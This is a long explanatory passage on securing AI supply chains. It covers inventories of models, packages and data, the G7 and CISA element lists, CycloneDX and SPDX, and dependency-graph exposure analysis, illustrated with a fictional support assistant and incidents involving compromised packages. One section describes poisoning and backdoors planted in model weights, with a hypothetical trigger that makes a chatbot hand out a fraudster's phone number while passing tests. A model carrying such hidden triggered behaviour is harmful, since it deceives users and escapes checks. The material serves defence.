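# Securing AI supply chains with dependency maps and vulnerability tracking

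## What an AI system is built from, and how its parts can fail

An AI supply chain is the code, trained models, data, tools and outside services that go into an AI system, along with the people and organisations that supply them. The term extends the older term "software supply chain", which covers the libraries and tools behind ordinary programs. Securing it means knowing which parts a system contains, finding out when one is defective or malicious, and repairing or replacing it. AI makes all of this harder, mainly because nobody can read a trained model the way a programmer reads code.

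A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. Courtenay Ngo of Microsoft, in an article for the industry group SAFECode, attributes the push for SBOMs to incidents like those involving SolarWinds and Log4j. In 2020 attackers hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, and more than 18,000 organisations installed it. In 2021 a severe flaw was found in Log4j, a free logging library used in so many products that companies struggled to tell which of their own systems contained it.

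### Packages

A package is a bundle of reusable code with a name and a version number. Programmers download packages from public registries. Most AI software is written in Python, whose main registry is PyPI. A dependency is a part that a system needs in order to be built or to run. Packages have their own dependencies, which the installation tool also fetches, along with any that those dependencies need. Dependencies that arrive this way are called transitive, and a developer who asks for one package may receive dozens of them that nobody on the team chose.

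LiteLLM is a popular open-source gateway library, which lets a program use many different language models through one interface. On 24 March 2026 an attacker published two versions of it on PyPI that stole passwords and access keys from the machines that ran them. PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes. Some people could have been exposed without knowing that they used LiteLLM. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), those at risk included people who had installed the package that day without naming an exact version, and people whose project contained another package, such as a framework for AI agents, that pulled in LiteLLM.

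The code that comes with open models has ordinary dependency problems too. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) looked at 52 open-source language models and found that about three quarters listed at least one vulnerable dependency. It did not establish how many of those vulnerabilities an attacker could exploit.

### Models, hubs and derivatives

A machine-learning model is a long calculation whose results depend on learned numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. Training a capable language model from scratch costs more than most companies can spend, so they start from a pretrained model, one that someone else has trained, and use it as it is or train it further. They download one or more large files of weights and a few small files, such as a configuration file and a tokenizer,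 which splits text into the units the model works on.

These files can hold billions of weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses the full download history of Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. The mean size of models downloaded in 2025 was 20.8 billion weights, and the median was 406 million, still far more than anyone could inspect by hand.

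Hugging Face is a model hub, a site where anyone can publish and download models and datasets. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) counted 1.86 million models there. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the security firm malspark was scanning 3.27 million public model repositories by November 2026. A third of the 1.86 million models had no model card, a document describing the model, and half of the cards ran to 238 words or fewer. Among the most downloaded models, those published by companies accounted for 69% of downloads up to 2022 but 37% in 2025, when those published by individual users had a slightly larger share.

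Many models on a hub descend from other models. The starting point is a base model, and whatever someone makes from it is a derivative. There are several ways to make one:

- Fine-tuning continues the training on new examples, for instance a firm's past conversations with customers.
- Quantising stores each weight less precisely, so that the model needs less memory.
- An adapter is a small extra set of weights that works only together with its base.
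- Merging blends the weights of two or more models into one.

Laufer and colleagues trace a family of models that begins with a language model from IBM's Granite 3.1 series. The base model had eighteen direct derivatives, five fine-tunes and thirteen quantisations. Only two of these, both fine-tunes, had derivatives of their own, but the family grew to 147 models across five generations, many made by outside developers. Anyone who downloads a model from the latest generation relies on the publisher of every model it descends from.

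Some groups now specialise in repackaging other people's models. Three that mostly convert models into more convenient formats (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) accounted for over 22% of downloads in the most recent year that Longpre and colleagues studied. So a person who runs a well-known chat model on their own computer quite often gets the file from someone other than the organisation that trained it.

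### Data, hosted models and build tools

AI systems use datasets for training and for retrieval, and bad data has to be corrected differently in each case. Training data shapes the model's weights, so deleting a bad file after training does not change the model. In retrieval-augmented generation, the application searches a store of documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the text it sends to the model. If a document in the store is corrected, the next answer can draw on the correction. Retrieval also has its own risks. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, list planted documents, outdated documents, and passages that a model may mistake for instructions.

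Users often cannot find out what data a model was trained on. Longpre and colleagues measured a drop in the share of downloads going to models with disclosed and available training data, from 79% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Some models' published metadata lists their base models and training data. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) used these listings to connect 12,180 code repositories to 3,988 language models and 708 datasets. This method can find only the links that publishers declared.

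Some developers run their models only on their own computers. Customers send text to the model and get text back through an API, an interface that lets one program make requests of another. The weights, source code and training data stay hidden. Ngo observes that an inventory entry for a closed model may hold little more than the vendor's name, a version and a file hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents).

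The software that sends requests to a model can fail even when the model itself is fine. In May 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of Mistral's Python package for accessing its models. LiteLLM was unaffected because it sends requests directly to Mistral's API and does not load that package.

The last parts are the tools that put the system together. A build pipeline is an automated sequence that fetches the packages, runs tests and security scans, wraps the result into an installable package or a container image (a bundle of a program with everything it needs to run), and publishes it. These tools need not be present in the finished product, so a list of its contents can easily omit them, but they often run alongside powerful credentials. LiteLLM believes its March incident began with Trivy, a security scanner in its own pipeline. Attackers had compromised Trivy, and stolen credentials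 then reportedly let them publish as LiteLLM.

In a second incident, in October, LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published a malicious release. The malicious code ran as soon as Python started, before any program had loaded LiteLLM, according to The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026). The signature offered no protection because a signature shows only where a release came from, and this one did come from LiteLLM's pipeline.

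Researchers have paid little attention to build tools. In *Lifting the Veil on Composition, Risks, and Mitigations*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) reviewed the literature on language model supply chains and found 218 papers on risks in data, models, prompts and code, compared with 8 on the toolchain.

### A support assistant in nine parts

A fictional company sells kitchen appliances and runs an online support assistant. A customer writes that a dishwasher is showing an error code. A small classifier labels the message as routine or angry. The application looks up the error code in a store of manuals and past solutions, then passes the question and the retrieved passages to the gateway library. Routine questions go to a chat model on the company's own inference server, a program that loads a model and answers requests to it. Angry or complicated ones go to a stronger model hosted by an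 AI developer. The machine-learning framework, a general library for running models, does the arithmetic for both the classifier and the inference server. The security scanner doesn't process customer messages; it runs each time the company builds a new version of the assistant.

| Part | Who supplies it | How it changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Application | The company's own developers | They release a new version, usually every week |
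| LLM gateway library | An open-source project, through PyPI | The build fetches the newest release unless the developers have fixed a version |
| Machine-learning framework | A large open-source project, through PyPI | The developers upgrade it, often because the inference server requires a newer version |
| Inference server | A different open-source project, as a container image | The operations team switches to a newer image |
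| Small classifier | An individual on a model hub | The publisher may replace the files at any time, or may never touch them again |
| Quantised open-weight chat model | An AI developer trained the base model; a community group quantised it and put it on the hub | The company downloads another file and switches over |
| Hosted model | An AI developer, through its API | The provider changes or retires it; the company can only choose among the versions on offer |
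| Retrieval dataset | The company's support staff, with some posts from a customer forum | A nightly job adds new and edited documents |
| Security scanner | An outside security project | The pipeline fetches the latest version at every build |

The company wrote one of these parts and most of another. The table leaves out the transitive dependencies of the gateway, framework and server, which would add many more rows.

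### Three kinds of weakness

The most familiar weakness is a programming mistake in a library. LiteLLM had one in the part of its proxy server that checks users' keys, where an attacker could inject database commands. A skilled reader of the code can find a mistake like this, and someone found and reported this one. The flaw is present in versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 and patched in version 1.83.7. It has a public identifier, CVE-2026-42208, that other people's tools can use to recognise it.

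Reading the code also reveals malware in a package, provided that one reads the published package itself. In March, LiteLLM's public source code was clean, and the malware existed only in the packages on PyPI. Replacing the package removes the malware, but the owner must also change every password and key it may have stolen. A version free of malware can still have an ordinary flaw. In March, LiteLLM advised users to stay on a known safe version such as 1.82.6, which was free of the malware but falls inside the range affected by a database flaw LiteLLM disclosed later.

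A model from a hub can also have code hidden in its files. Saving a model turns it into a stream of bytes, and loading it turns the bytes back into a model. Python's long-standing format for this, pickle, allows the stream to contain instructions that run during loading. Loading a file in a way that lets such code run is called unsafe deserialisation. Reading the application's source code would not reveal the problem, because the line that loads the model by name looks harmless. Someone has to examine the model file itself, usually with a scanner, but researchers have built pickle files that get past scanners.

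*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes a real counterpart to the assistant's small classifier, a sentiment classifier on Hugging Face with over 655,000 downloads. A security database had flagged it because loading it could run arbitrary code, though the file does no harm to someone who never loads it. The paper reports that 449 code repositories referred to the classifier and that 24 models were fine-tuned from it, some in the same unsafe format.

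This kind of weakness can often be fixed, because the hidden code is separate from the weights. The publisher or a careful user can save the same weights in a format that holds only numbers, and the model will behave as before. But this creates a new file and doesn't change the copies and derivatives that other people already have.

Unwanted behaviour planted in the weights is the hardest to deal with. Natanzi and Tang describe poisoning as altering the data or feedback so that a model learns behaviour of the attacker's choosing. In a backdoor, the behaviour appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Suppose that someone had trained the assistant's chat model to give out a fraudster's telephone number whenever a customer mentions one particular oven. It would answer every other question normally and pass any test that happened to leave out that oven. Reading the code reveals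 nothing, and neither does a scan for hidden code, because the file contains only weights and no single weight stands for the telephone number. (Some backdoors sit in the structure of the model's calculation instead, which at least gives an inspector something to examine.)

A patch also cannot remove the behaviour by correcting a line of code. The company could train the model further and test it again, but if the false number stopped appearing, the behaviour might be gone or the tests might have missed the trigger. Replacing the model is the surer remedy, as long as the replacement is not derived from the same weights. The culprit would be hard to identify, since both the developer of the base model and the group that quantised it could have altered the weights. The company does not have the hosted model's weights, so it must rely on the provider to find and remove such a behaviour.

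## Drawing up the inventory

The table of nine parts shows who supplies each one, but it lacks the detail the company would need to respond to a warning. It has no version numbers, so if the gateway library were LiteLLM, the company could not tell from the table whether it runs a release with the database flaw. If someone reported a malicious classifier on the hub, the entry "small classifier" would be too vague to show whether the company runs that one. An inventory has to identify each part exactly enough for a program to compare it with lists of known problems.

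The inventory for ordinary software is called a software bill of materials (SBOM). An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is an SBOM that also covers models, datasets and other AI parts. Official documents call it an "SBOM for AI".

### The G7's fifty elements

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*. It lists 50 pieces of information, called elements, in seven clusters. These add to the elements of an ordinary SBOM, which an AI system also needs because it is software.

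| Cluster | Elements | What it records | In the support assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metadata | 10 | The inventory itself: its author, date, format and tool, and how the listed parts relate | The company's name and the date of the last update |
| System | 9 | The system as a whole, its components and the flow of data between them | A customer's message goes to the classifier, then to one of two models |
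| Models | 13 | Each model's name, identifier, producer, hash, training and licence | One entry each for the classifier, the chat model and the hosted model |
| Datasets | 10 | Each dataset's identity, origin, sensitivity and licence | Manuals, past solutions and forum posts |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software needed to run the system, and a link to a list of its hardware | The inference server's runtime |
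| Security | 4 | Protective measures, certifications, the producer's security policy and links to known flaws | Access controls on the document store |
| Performance indicators | 2 | Results of security tests, and operating figures such as uptime | The share of hostile test messages that the assistant handled properly |

The clusters overlap in places. The system and infrastructure descriptions both mention frameworks, so two suppliers could list the same machine-learning framework under different clusters.

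When a warning arrives, the company will rely mostly on a few of the model elements. A program uses the model identifier to search a database of flaws. The working group asks for at least one identifier, preferably in a common scheme, and for all of them if a model has several. The model's name is a separate element for human readers. Names alone don't reliably identify a model, because organisations reuse and abbreviate them, as Friedman and Leiserson (2026) point out in *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank.

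The hash identifies the exact file an entry describes. Changing a single weight changes the hash. If a researcher publishes the hash of a malicious model file, the company can check for that file in seconds, but the check finds only identical copies. Quantising the malicious model, or saving it in another format, produces a new file with a new hash, and any planted behaviour may survive. For a hosted model, the company has no file to hash, and the working group tells authors in this case to record the hash as unknown.

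Finding altered copies requires knowing a model's lineage, the chain of derivation that links it to its ancestors. The G7 list has no separate element for lineage and instead includes it under "Model description", alongside the model's abilities and limitations. A better place to record it is the metadata cluster, which has a relationship that marks one component as "largely derived from" another. Software can follow this relationship from model to model, whereas it would have to interpret a sentence in a description. The working group does not define "largely", so it is unclear how to treat a merge of four models in equal parts.

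Vulnerability referencing requires only a link to a database or repository of known flaws in the model. A fixed link to the provider's own security page is enough, but somebody has to open that page to learn about any flaws. To get automatic alerts, the company needs a program that regularly looks up the model's identifier, so a good identifier is more useful than this link.

### What the general list adds

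In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner agencies replaced the US government's general SBOM list from 2021. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) applies to all software, including AI, but has no elements specific to AI. For each component it adds a hash, the algorithm that produced it, and a licence. The other new fields describe the SBOM document: its version, its format, the tool that produced it, its author's signature, and its "generation context", the stage of development at which the author made it.

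The agencies also changed the rule on empty fields. A blank could mean that the SBOM's author did not know the answer or did not want to give it, and authors should now state which. The label describes what the SBOM's author knows, even if the part's maker knows more. If a model's publisher keeps the training data secret, the support assistant's company records the data as unknown. If the company knows where its forum posts came from but omits this from a customer's copy, it should mark the information as withheld.

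The 2021 list required only top-level dependencies, and the new one also covers transitive dependencies. CISA wants customers to be able to conclude that a product is unaffected by a flawed component if the SBOM doesn't list that component. That conclusion is risky for an AI system because SBOM authors may leave out files that are not code, and they could reasonably count weights, prompts and retrieval documents as such files.

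An inventory can also omit the model that another model was derived from. The agencies define a dependency as a component that another component needs to operate. An adapter needs its base model, so the base model counts as a dependency. But a fine-tuned model runs without the model it came from, so a company that followed only the general list could omit the earlier model and still comply. The company therefore needs the G7 elements as well.

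### Identifiers for packages and models

A package URL, or PURL, describes where a package comes from. The PURL for the repaired version of LiteLLM is `pkg:pypi/litellm@1.83.7`. It begins with `pkg`, as every PURL does, followed by the type (here the registry, PyPI), the name and the version. A PURL can also include a namespace, such as the account that owns the package, and extra details at the end. Anyone who knows where a package came from can write its PURL without asking permission.

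Common Platform Enumeration (CPE) is an older scheme that describes a product by its vendor, name and version. For example, Log4j 2.14.1 is `cpe:2.3:a:apache:log4j:2.14.1:*:*:*:*:*:*:*`. The US National Vulnerability Database keeps the official dictionary of these names. The dictionary suits commercial products, but it is unlikely to have an entry for an individual's classifier on a model hub. Both schemes can also lead to false or missed matches.

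PURL has a type for Hugging Face, but a PURL that gives only the account and the model's name doesn't identify a fixed set of files, because the publisher can replace the repository's contents at any time. Two people who download "the same" model a month apart may get different weights. Hugging Face keeps its repositories in Git, which records every change to the files and gives each recorded state a long identifier, the commit hash. A model's revision ID on the hub corresponds to a commit hash, according to *Hugging Face Repositories*, documentation from JFrog, which sells software for storing packages. The commit hash can therefore serve as a model's version number, and it is more reliable than a package's version number, which a publisher can reuse for different files.

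A PURL usually refers to the whole repository, even with the commit hash. A repository may hold the same model in several formats, such as a pickle file that can run code and a file of plain numbers, so the company should also record the name and hash of the file it loads. It can then use the commit hash to fetch the same state of the repository again and the file hash to check that the file on its server is the one it examined.

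### CycloneDX and SPDX

Programs exchange SBOMs mainly in two formats, CycloneDX and SPDX. CycloneDX comes from the security community OWASP, and Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) defines its version 1.7. SPDX is a Linux Foundation project. CISA lets the SBOM's producer choose the format and advises recipients to accept either.

CycloneDX is at heart a list of components. A model is a component of the type `machine-learning-model`, and its model card and other details sit inside its entry. So does its ancestry, in a field called `pedigree`. For the assistant's quantised chat model, reduced to the essentials, the entry looks like this:

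```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "chat-model-q4",
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [
      { "type": "machine-learning-model", "name": "chat-model" }
    ]
  }
}
```

SPDX 3 is built as a graph. Each model is an element of its own, called an `AIPackage`, and each connection between two elements is a further element. The same derivation, again simplified, takes this form:

```json
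{
  "type": "Relationship",
  "from": "chat-model-q4",
  "relationshipType": "descendantOf",
  "to": ["chat-model"]
}
```

The difference matters when several models share a base. In SPDX, they can all point to one element. In CycloneDX, each entry may contain its own copy of the base model's details, so a program has to match the copies to each other. This is easy if each copy has a PURL with a commit hash, but unreliable if each has only a name.

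SPDX also has more precise vocabulary for data. Its version 3.0.1 relationships include `trainedOn` and `testedOn`, which link a model to the datasets used to train and test it. An application can list a model as a data file, but in SPDX this relationship does not imply dependency, so an author who wants the model to appear in a search for dependencies should also add `dependsOn`. SPDX's *AI* profile requires every model to have exactly one declared licence, the one found in its files, and exactly one concluded licence, the one that the inventory's author decides applies.

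CycloneDX is ahead of SPDX on hosted models. Its separate "services" category for outside APIs can record each service's address, whether it requires a login, and what kinds of data flow in each direction. SPDX is adding a profile for services in version 3.1 and increasing the number of relationship types from 59 to 76 (Bennet, *What's new in SPDX 3.1*, 2026). The project published a first release candidate in January 2026 and warned that features might still change (SPDX, *News & Announcements*, 2026).

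Neither `ancestors` nor `descendantOf` shows whether someone fine-tuned, quantised or merged the parent. The method affects how likely the parent's flaws are to carry over, so it belongs in a note.

A valid file in either format can be nearly useless for security. The SPDX AI Working Group's minimal example, which describes a sentiment classifier much like the assistant's, lists energy use, number of training rounds and test score, but no file hash or base model. The example in CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* names an ancestor and details fairness and limitations, but it has no hash or PURL either. Both formats can record this information, but anyone who copies the examples as templates will have to add it.

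### Before, during and after the build

An inventory's contents depend on when someone makes it, so the agencies added generation context to the general list. The choices for the support assistant compare as follows.

| Made from | What it contains | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source code, before the build | Packages that the developers asked for, and models named in the code | Exact versions that nobody has fixed, many transitive dependencies, and models named in settings kept elsewhere |
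| The build | Exact versions of everything that goes into the finished package or image | Anything that the system fetches or changes after it starts |
| The running system | Installed packages, loaded models and adapters, and outside services in use | Parts that are idle during the inspection, the build tools, and whatever lies behind a hosted API |

An inventory made at build time is the most accurate for packages, but it often misses models because many inference servers download their model when they start. If the code requests the model by name alone, two servers that start from the same image a week apart can run different weights despite having identical build inventories. Each server can fill this gap by computing the hash of the model file it has loaded and adding that hash to the inventory.

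Adapters cause a similar error. A server may load them on top of a base model and switch between them while running, so an inventory that lists only the base model can misdescribe what customers are using even if every entry is correct. Prompts, the standing instructions that the company places before each customer's question, are even easier to overlook. Staff may edit them through an administration page without a new build to trigger a new inventory. None of the G7's 50 elements is specifically for prompts, but the company can list a prompt as a separate component with a version and a hash, as it would a configuration file.

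Hosted models are the hardest to track. The provider can replace a model without changing its name, and the company using it cannot detect the change by inspecting its own servers. The company can record the date, the address it calls and, if the provider offers specific versions, the exact one it requests. It can also repeat a fixed set of test questions and look for sudden changes in the answers, though a small change to the model may not show.

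Some AI systems, especially agents, pick up tools and data sources while they work and drop them afterwards. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that an AIBOM can list what such a system is built from but cannot fully capture its state or behaviour at a given moment.

Developers who train their own models have the data and settings at hand during training, and *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that records them automatically. In tests on a single consumer graphics card, the time needed to produce the AIBOM stayed nearly constant as training runs grew longer. The extra time is therefore a weak excuse for leaving these details out. The platform does not help a company that downloads a model whose developer kept no such record.

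### How accurate the generators are

Writing these files by hand for every release is impractical, so companies use generators. In the largest test so far of how much a generator can fill in from what publishers provide, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran an OWASP generator on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The generator scores its own output out of 100. For each of five categories, it multiplies the fraction of fields filled by the category's weight. It then adds up the results and applies a penalty if too many important fields are missing.

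The mean score was 54.31 and the highest 68.7. Even these scores are inflated, because 20 of the points are for fields such as the format's name and the file's serial number, which the generator fills in automatically. Every AIBOM had a name, a version and a PURL for the model. A licence appeared in 73.14% of them, datasets in 39.35% and technical limitations in 16.74%. Almost all had a description, but only 211, or 0.22%, had one that went beyond placeholder text.

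Publishers are probably not to blame for all the gaps. None of the 97,940 files listed an intended use, although many model cards have a section on it, which suggests that the generator failed to extract it. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's methods may have influenced which fields appear. They measured only whether fields were filled, not whether their contents were true. Many of the 269 top-scoring models were quantised or redistributed copies of well-known models, so a high score does not mean that the files came from the original developer.

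Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues (2026) did check correctness, in a much smaller test reported in *AIGen*. Their generator copies settings and results directly from a developer's training records and has a language model write the descriptive fields from code and documentation. They rated 124 fields from eight projects, and judged 59% perfect and 32% good. Fields copied from records were consistently perfect, but the language model occasionally made things up. When the generator cannot establish a licence, it enters the SPDX value "NoAssertion", which at least shows the reader that something is missing. Pepe and colleagues were grading their own tool on a small sample. They also used a small language model, so the results are weak evidence of what a stronger one would achieve.

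In an industrial trial in 2024, programs using public sources could fill only 40% of the AIBOM fields for third-party models, according to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025). *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) reports that most studies evaluating generators of ordinary SBOMs found errors in the output, and some found that different tools gave inconsistent results for the same project.

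It makes sense to let software fill in the identifiers, versions and hashes, and to have a person check anything written in sentences. Running two generators and comparing their output is an easy way to find missing packages.

### The classifier's entry

The company's entry for its small classifier might look like this. All the details are fictional.

| Field | Entry | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
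| Name | ticket-tone | Hub page |
| Producer | Hub account "mkessler"; real identity unknown | Hub page |
| Version | Unknown; the publisher gives no version number | Hub page |
| Identifier | `pkg:huggingface/mkessler/ticket-tone@7c1e0b5d94f2a86e3d07b1c9a45f6e2280d3c71b` | Commit that the company downloaded |
| File and format | pytorch_model.bin, pickle | Inspection of the server |
| Hash | 9f2c41…b07e, SHA-256 (shortened) | Computed from the loaded file |
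| Licence | Unknown; the model card has none | Model card |
| Lineage | Fine-tuned from a small English language model; which commit of it is unknown | Publisher's statement, unchecked |
| Training data | Unknown; the card mentions "support messages" | Model card |
| Known flaws | No security page from the publisher; flaw databases last searched on 1 December 2026 | The company's own search |
| Used by | Support application, through the machine-learning framework | Source code and running system |
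| Generation context | After build, from the running system | The company |
| Author of the entry | The company's platform team | The company |

The third column shows which entries the company has checked and which it has copied. Neither official list includes this column, but without it the lineage would look as reliable as the hash. File format is also an addition, since none of the G7's thirteen model elements specifically covers it. The format determines whether loading the file can run hidden code.

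The unknown fields are useful because each one shows something the company cannot do. Without a licence, it may have no right to use the classifier. If somebody reports a backdoor in one release of the base model, the company cannot tell whether its copy descends from that release. Since the publisher has no security page and may be unreachable, the company should not count on a warning or a repaired version. A cautious manager might read this entry and decide to replace the classifier before anything goes wrong.

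### Whether the effort is worthwhile

There are reasonable objections to drawing up an inventory. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group describes the G7 elements as "not mandatory". An inventory goes out of date with the next download, and security tools will never read many of them. The working group acknowledges this last problem, stating that an SBOM for AI "by itself is not sufficient" and that organisations need to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

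Friedman and Leiserson favour AIBOMs but criticise the G7 list. They argue that a voluntary list cannot serve as a baseline, and that elements such as "security controls" are too open-ended for different organisations to fill in consistently. Their own draft adds 21 fields for datasets and models to a full SBOM, though they admit that some, such as a dataset's country of origin, are not yet ready for automation. They want a neutral non-profit to convene industry, researchers and governments to settle the final list. Friedman led earlier US government work on SBOMs, and the proposal largely repeats the open process behind the 2021 list.

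The evidence on generators gives some support for starting now. In the study by Erfan and colleagues, the fields that software filled in every time were the name, version and PURL, which a company needs first when checking whether it has a component that someone has just reported. The worst gaps were in descriptions, limitations and training data, which matter more for choosing a model than for searching an inventory in an emergency. CISA maintains that organisations with SBOMs respond to new flaws much faster than those without, but gives no figures. The reasoning is sound for packages, as anyone who had to search for Log4j by hand would confirm. For models, it holds only if the inventory includes lineage, since the reported model may be an ancestor of the one in use.

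Automation can mostly keep the inventory from going stale. CISA expects a new SBOM with every release, and a build pipeline can produce one each time with little effort. Prompts or models fetched at start-up can change without a release, so they need a separate trigger to update the inventory.

Making the lists less voluntary will take pressure from buyers or the law. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require an SBOM for many products from December 2027. For AI parts, Friedman and Leiserson suggest starting with a contract term that requires suppliers to keep an inventory good enough to assess new flaws promptly, without prescribing a format. The payment card industry already has a similar rule for software components. Because the customer never sees the inventory and has to trust the supplier, Friedman and Leiserson would move to a required AIBOM once there is agreement on its contents.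 The kitchen-appliance company could use its own contracts in the same way. It most needs the hosted model's provider to promise notice before changing the model, because the model is the only part of the assistant whose changes the company cannot record itself.

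## Turning the inventory into a dependency graph and finding the weak points

With a good inventory, the company can look up whether the support assistant contains a particular part. But when a warning about a part arrives, the company needs to know which of its systems the part could affect. Some will rely on it only through other parts, and their developers may never have heard of it. To find these systems, the company joins its inventories into a dependency graph, a map whose nodes are parts and whose arrows run from each part to the parts it relies on.

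A program can do most of the joining by merging entries into one node when two inventories list the same versioned PURL or file hash. If an entry has only a name, a person has to decide what it refers to. It helps to give each version of a package its own node and to group the versions under the project that publishes them. The company can then search from a specific version after a warning about that release. When it is looking for weak points in advance, it searches from the project, because the malicious release does not exist yet.

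### Typing the arrows

Each arrow in the graph needs a type, because "depends on" covers several kinds of relationship and problems spread differently through each kind. Five types are enough for most AI systems.

| Arrow | Meaning | In the support assistant | What a bad part can pass on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| includes | The first part contains the second and runs or loads it | Application → gateway library | Malicious code and ordinary flaws |
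| derived from | Someone made the first model out of the second | Quantised chat model → base model | Planted behaviour |
| trained on | The model learned from the dataset | Classifier → "support messages" | Whatever the data taught it at the time of training |
| built with | A tool handled the part during production | Application → security scanner | Altered output and stolen credentials |
| calls | The first part sends requests to the second while running | Gateway library → hosted model | Wrong answers, outages, and leaks of whatever the first part sends |

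The inventory formats already include some of these types. SPDX's `descendantOf` and `trainedOn` become "derived from" and "trained on" arrows, and the outside services listed in CycloneDX become "calls" arrows. The "built with" arrows usually take more work because someone has to get them from the build pipeline's settings.

The attack on Mistral's Python package shows why an arrow's type matters. LiteLLM has a "calls" arrow to Mistral's API but no "includes" arrow to the package, so an untyped arrow from LiteLLM to "Mistral" would have caused a false alarm. It was also possible to miss a real risk, since LiteLLM pointed out that anyone who had installed the malicious version alongside LiteLLM for their own code still had to act.

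### Exposure and the reverse search

The exposure of a part is the set of deployed systems that reach it through the graph, directly or indirectly. For ranking parts, the useful figure is the size of that set. If S is the set of all deployed systems and v is the part, then

`exposure(v) = |{ s ∈ S : a path of arrows leads from s to v }|`

where the vertical bars count the members of the set between them. A system counts once, however many paths lead from it to the part.

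One could compute this by starting at each system in turn and following every arrow to see whether it leads to v. It is much quicker to start at v and walk backwards. The program looks up the parts with an arrow to v, then the parts with an arrow to those, and continues until it finds nothing new. Then it keeps only the deployed systems and counts them. In Python:

```python
def exposure(v, users, deployed):
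    seen = {v}
    to_check = [v]
    while to_check:
        part = to_check.pop()
        for user in users[part]:
            if user not in seen:
                seen.add(user)
                to_check.append(user)
    return seen & deployed
```

Here `users[part]` holds every part with an arrow pointing directly at `part`, and `deployed` is the set S. The function returns the systems themselves because someone will have to check them. The length of the result is the exposure. The set `seen` prevents double counting and stops the search from looping forever if two packages depend on each other. Because the search handles each part and each arrow at most once, it is fast even on a graph with many thousands of parts.

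### A fleet of twelve systems

Suppose that the kitchen-appliance company runs twelve systems, of which the support assistant is one.

| System | Its arrows |
| --- | --- |
| Support assistant | includes the gateway library and the machine-learning framework |
| Recipe search | includes the gateway library and the machine-learning framework |
| Warranty-claims agent | includes an agent framework |
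| Parts-ordering agent | includes the same agent framework |
| Returns agent | includes the same agent framework |
| Prompt-testing dashboard | includes an evaluation tool |
| Weekly quality report | includes the same evaluation tool |
| Website chat window | calls the support assistant |
| Call-centre console | calls the support assistant |
| Dealer portal | calls the warranty-claims agent |
| Invoice scanner | includes the machine-learning framework |
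| Demand forecast | includes the machine-learning framework |

The agent framework and the evaluation tool are PyPI packages, and both include the gateway library. One pipeline builds all twelve systems and runs the same security scanner on each, so every system also has a "built with" arrow to the scanner.

Only two systems, the support assistant and the recipe search, use the gateway library directly. The reverse search finds these first, along with the agent framework and the evaluation tool. The next step adds seven systems: the chat window and the console, which call the support assistant; the three agents; and the two systems that include the evaluation tool. The last step adds the dealer portal. Eight systems therefore rely on the gateway library indirectly, and with the two direct users its exposure is ten.

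| Part | Systems with a direct arrow | Exposure | Exposure through "includes" alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security scanner | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Gateway library | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Machine-learning framework | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Agent framework | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Evaluation tool | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Going by direct users, the company would worry about the machine-learning framework twice as much as about the gateway library. Exposure reverses the order.

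The last column comes from running the same search but following only the "includes" arrows. It is the right count when a malicious release steals passwords from the machines that run it. Seven systems would contain the malware. The chat window, the console and the dealer portal would not, but they send customers' messages to systems that would, so the company should clean the seven and then work out what the other three passed on. The scanner's misleading zero also appears in this column, because the part with the highest exposure in the fleet is absent from all twelve finished products.

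All these figures depend on the map being complete. A missing arrow makes the calculated exposure too low, and "derived from" arrows are missing especially often because many publishers do not record what their models came from. The company can also calculate exposure only for systems it knows about. For other systems, it has only rough substitutes, such as counting the public code repositories that refer to a model. Nguyen and colleagues found 449 that refer to one unsafe sentiment classifier, but any of them may be an abandoned experiment or a product with a million users.

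### What else makes a part a weak point

Exposure measures how far a problem could spread from a part, not how likely the problem is or how much harm it would do, so the company should record other properties alongside it.

Access to credentials probably matters most. A component that can access passwords and keys can do serious damage even if only one system uses it. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), published by Mozilla.ai, argues that gateway libraries are unusually valuable targets because they hold the keys for every model provider an organisation uses. Mozilla.ai uses the article to promote its own competing gateway, but the argument is sound and applies equally to that gateway.

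When a dependency is unpinned, the build chooses its version each time it runs, usually the newest release. Its arrow in the graph therefore leads to whatever the publisher, or someone with the publisher's password, uploads next. With a pinned version, users have at least had time to report problems.

The number of people who can publish the part also matters. If only one person can, a single stolen account is enough for an attack, and a repair has to wait until that person is available and willing to make it. A larger team repairs faster but has more accounts to steal, so having more publishers does not always mean lower risk.

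The last property is whether the company could manage without the part. Mozilla.ai advertises a two-step migration from LiteLLM to its own gateway, and even if the real work took a week, a gateway would be fairly easy to replace. A base model that the company has fine-tuned is much harder to replace, because it would have to repeat the training and testing on a different base.

For four of the fleet's parts, the record might look like this:

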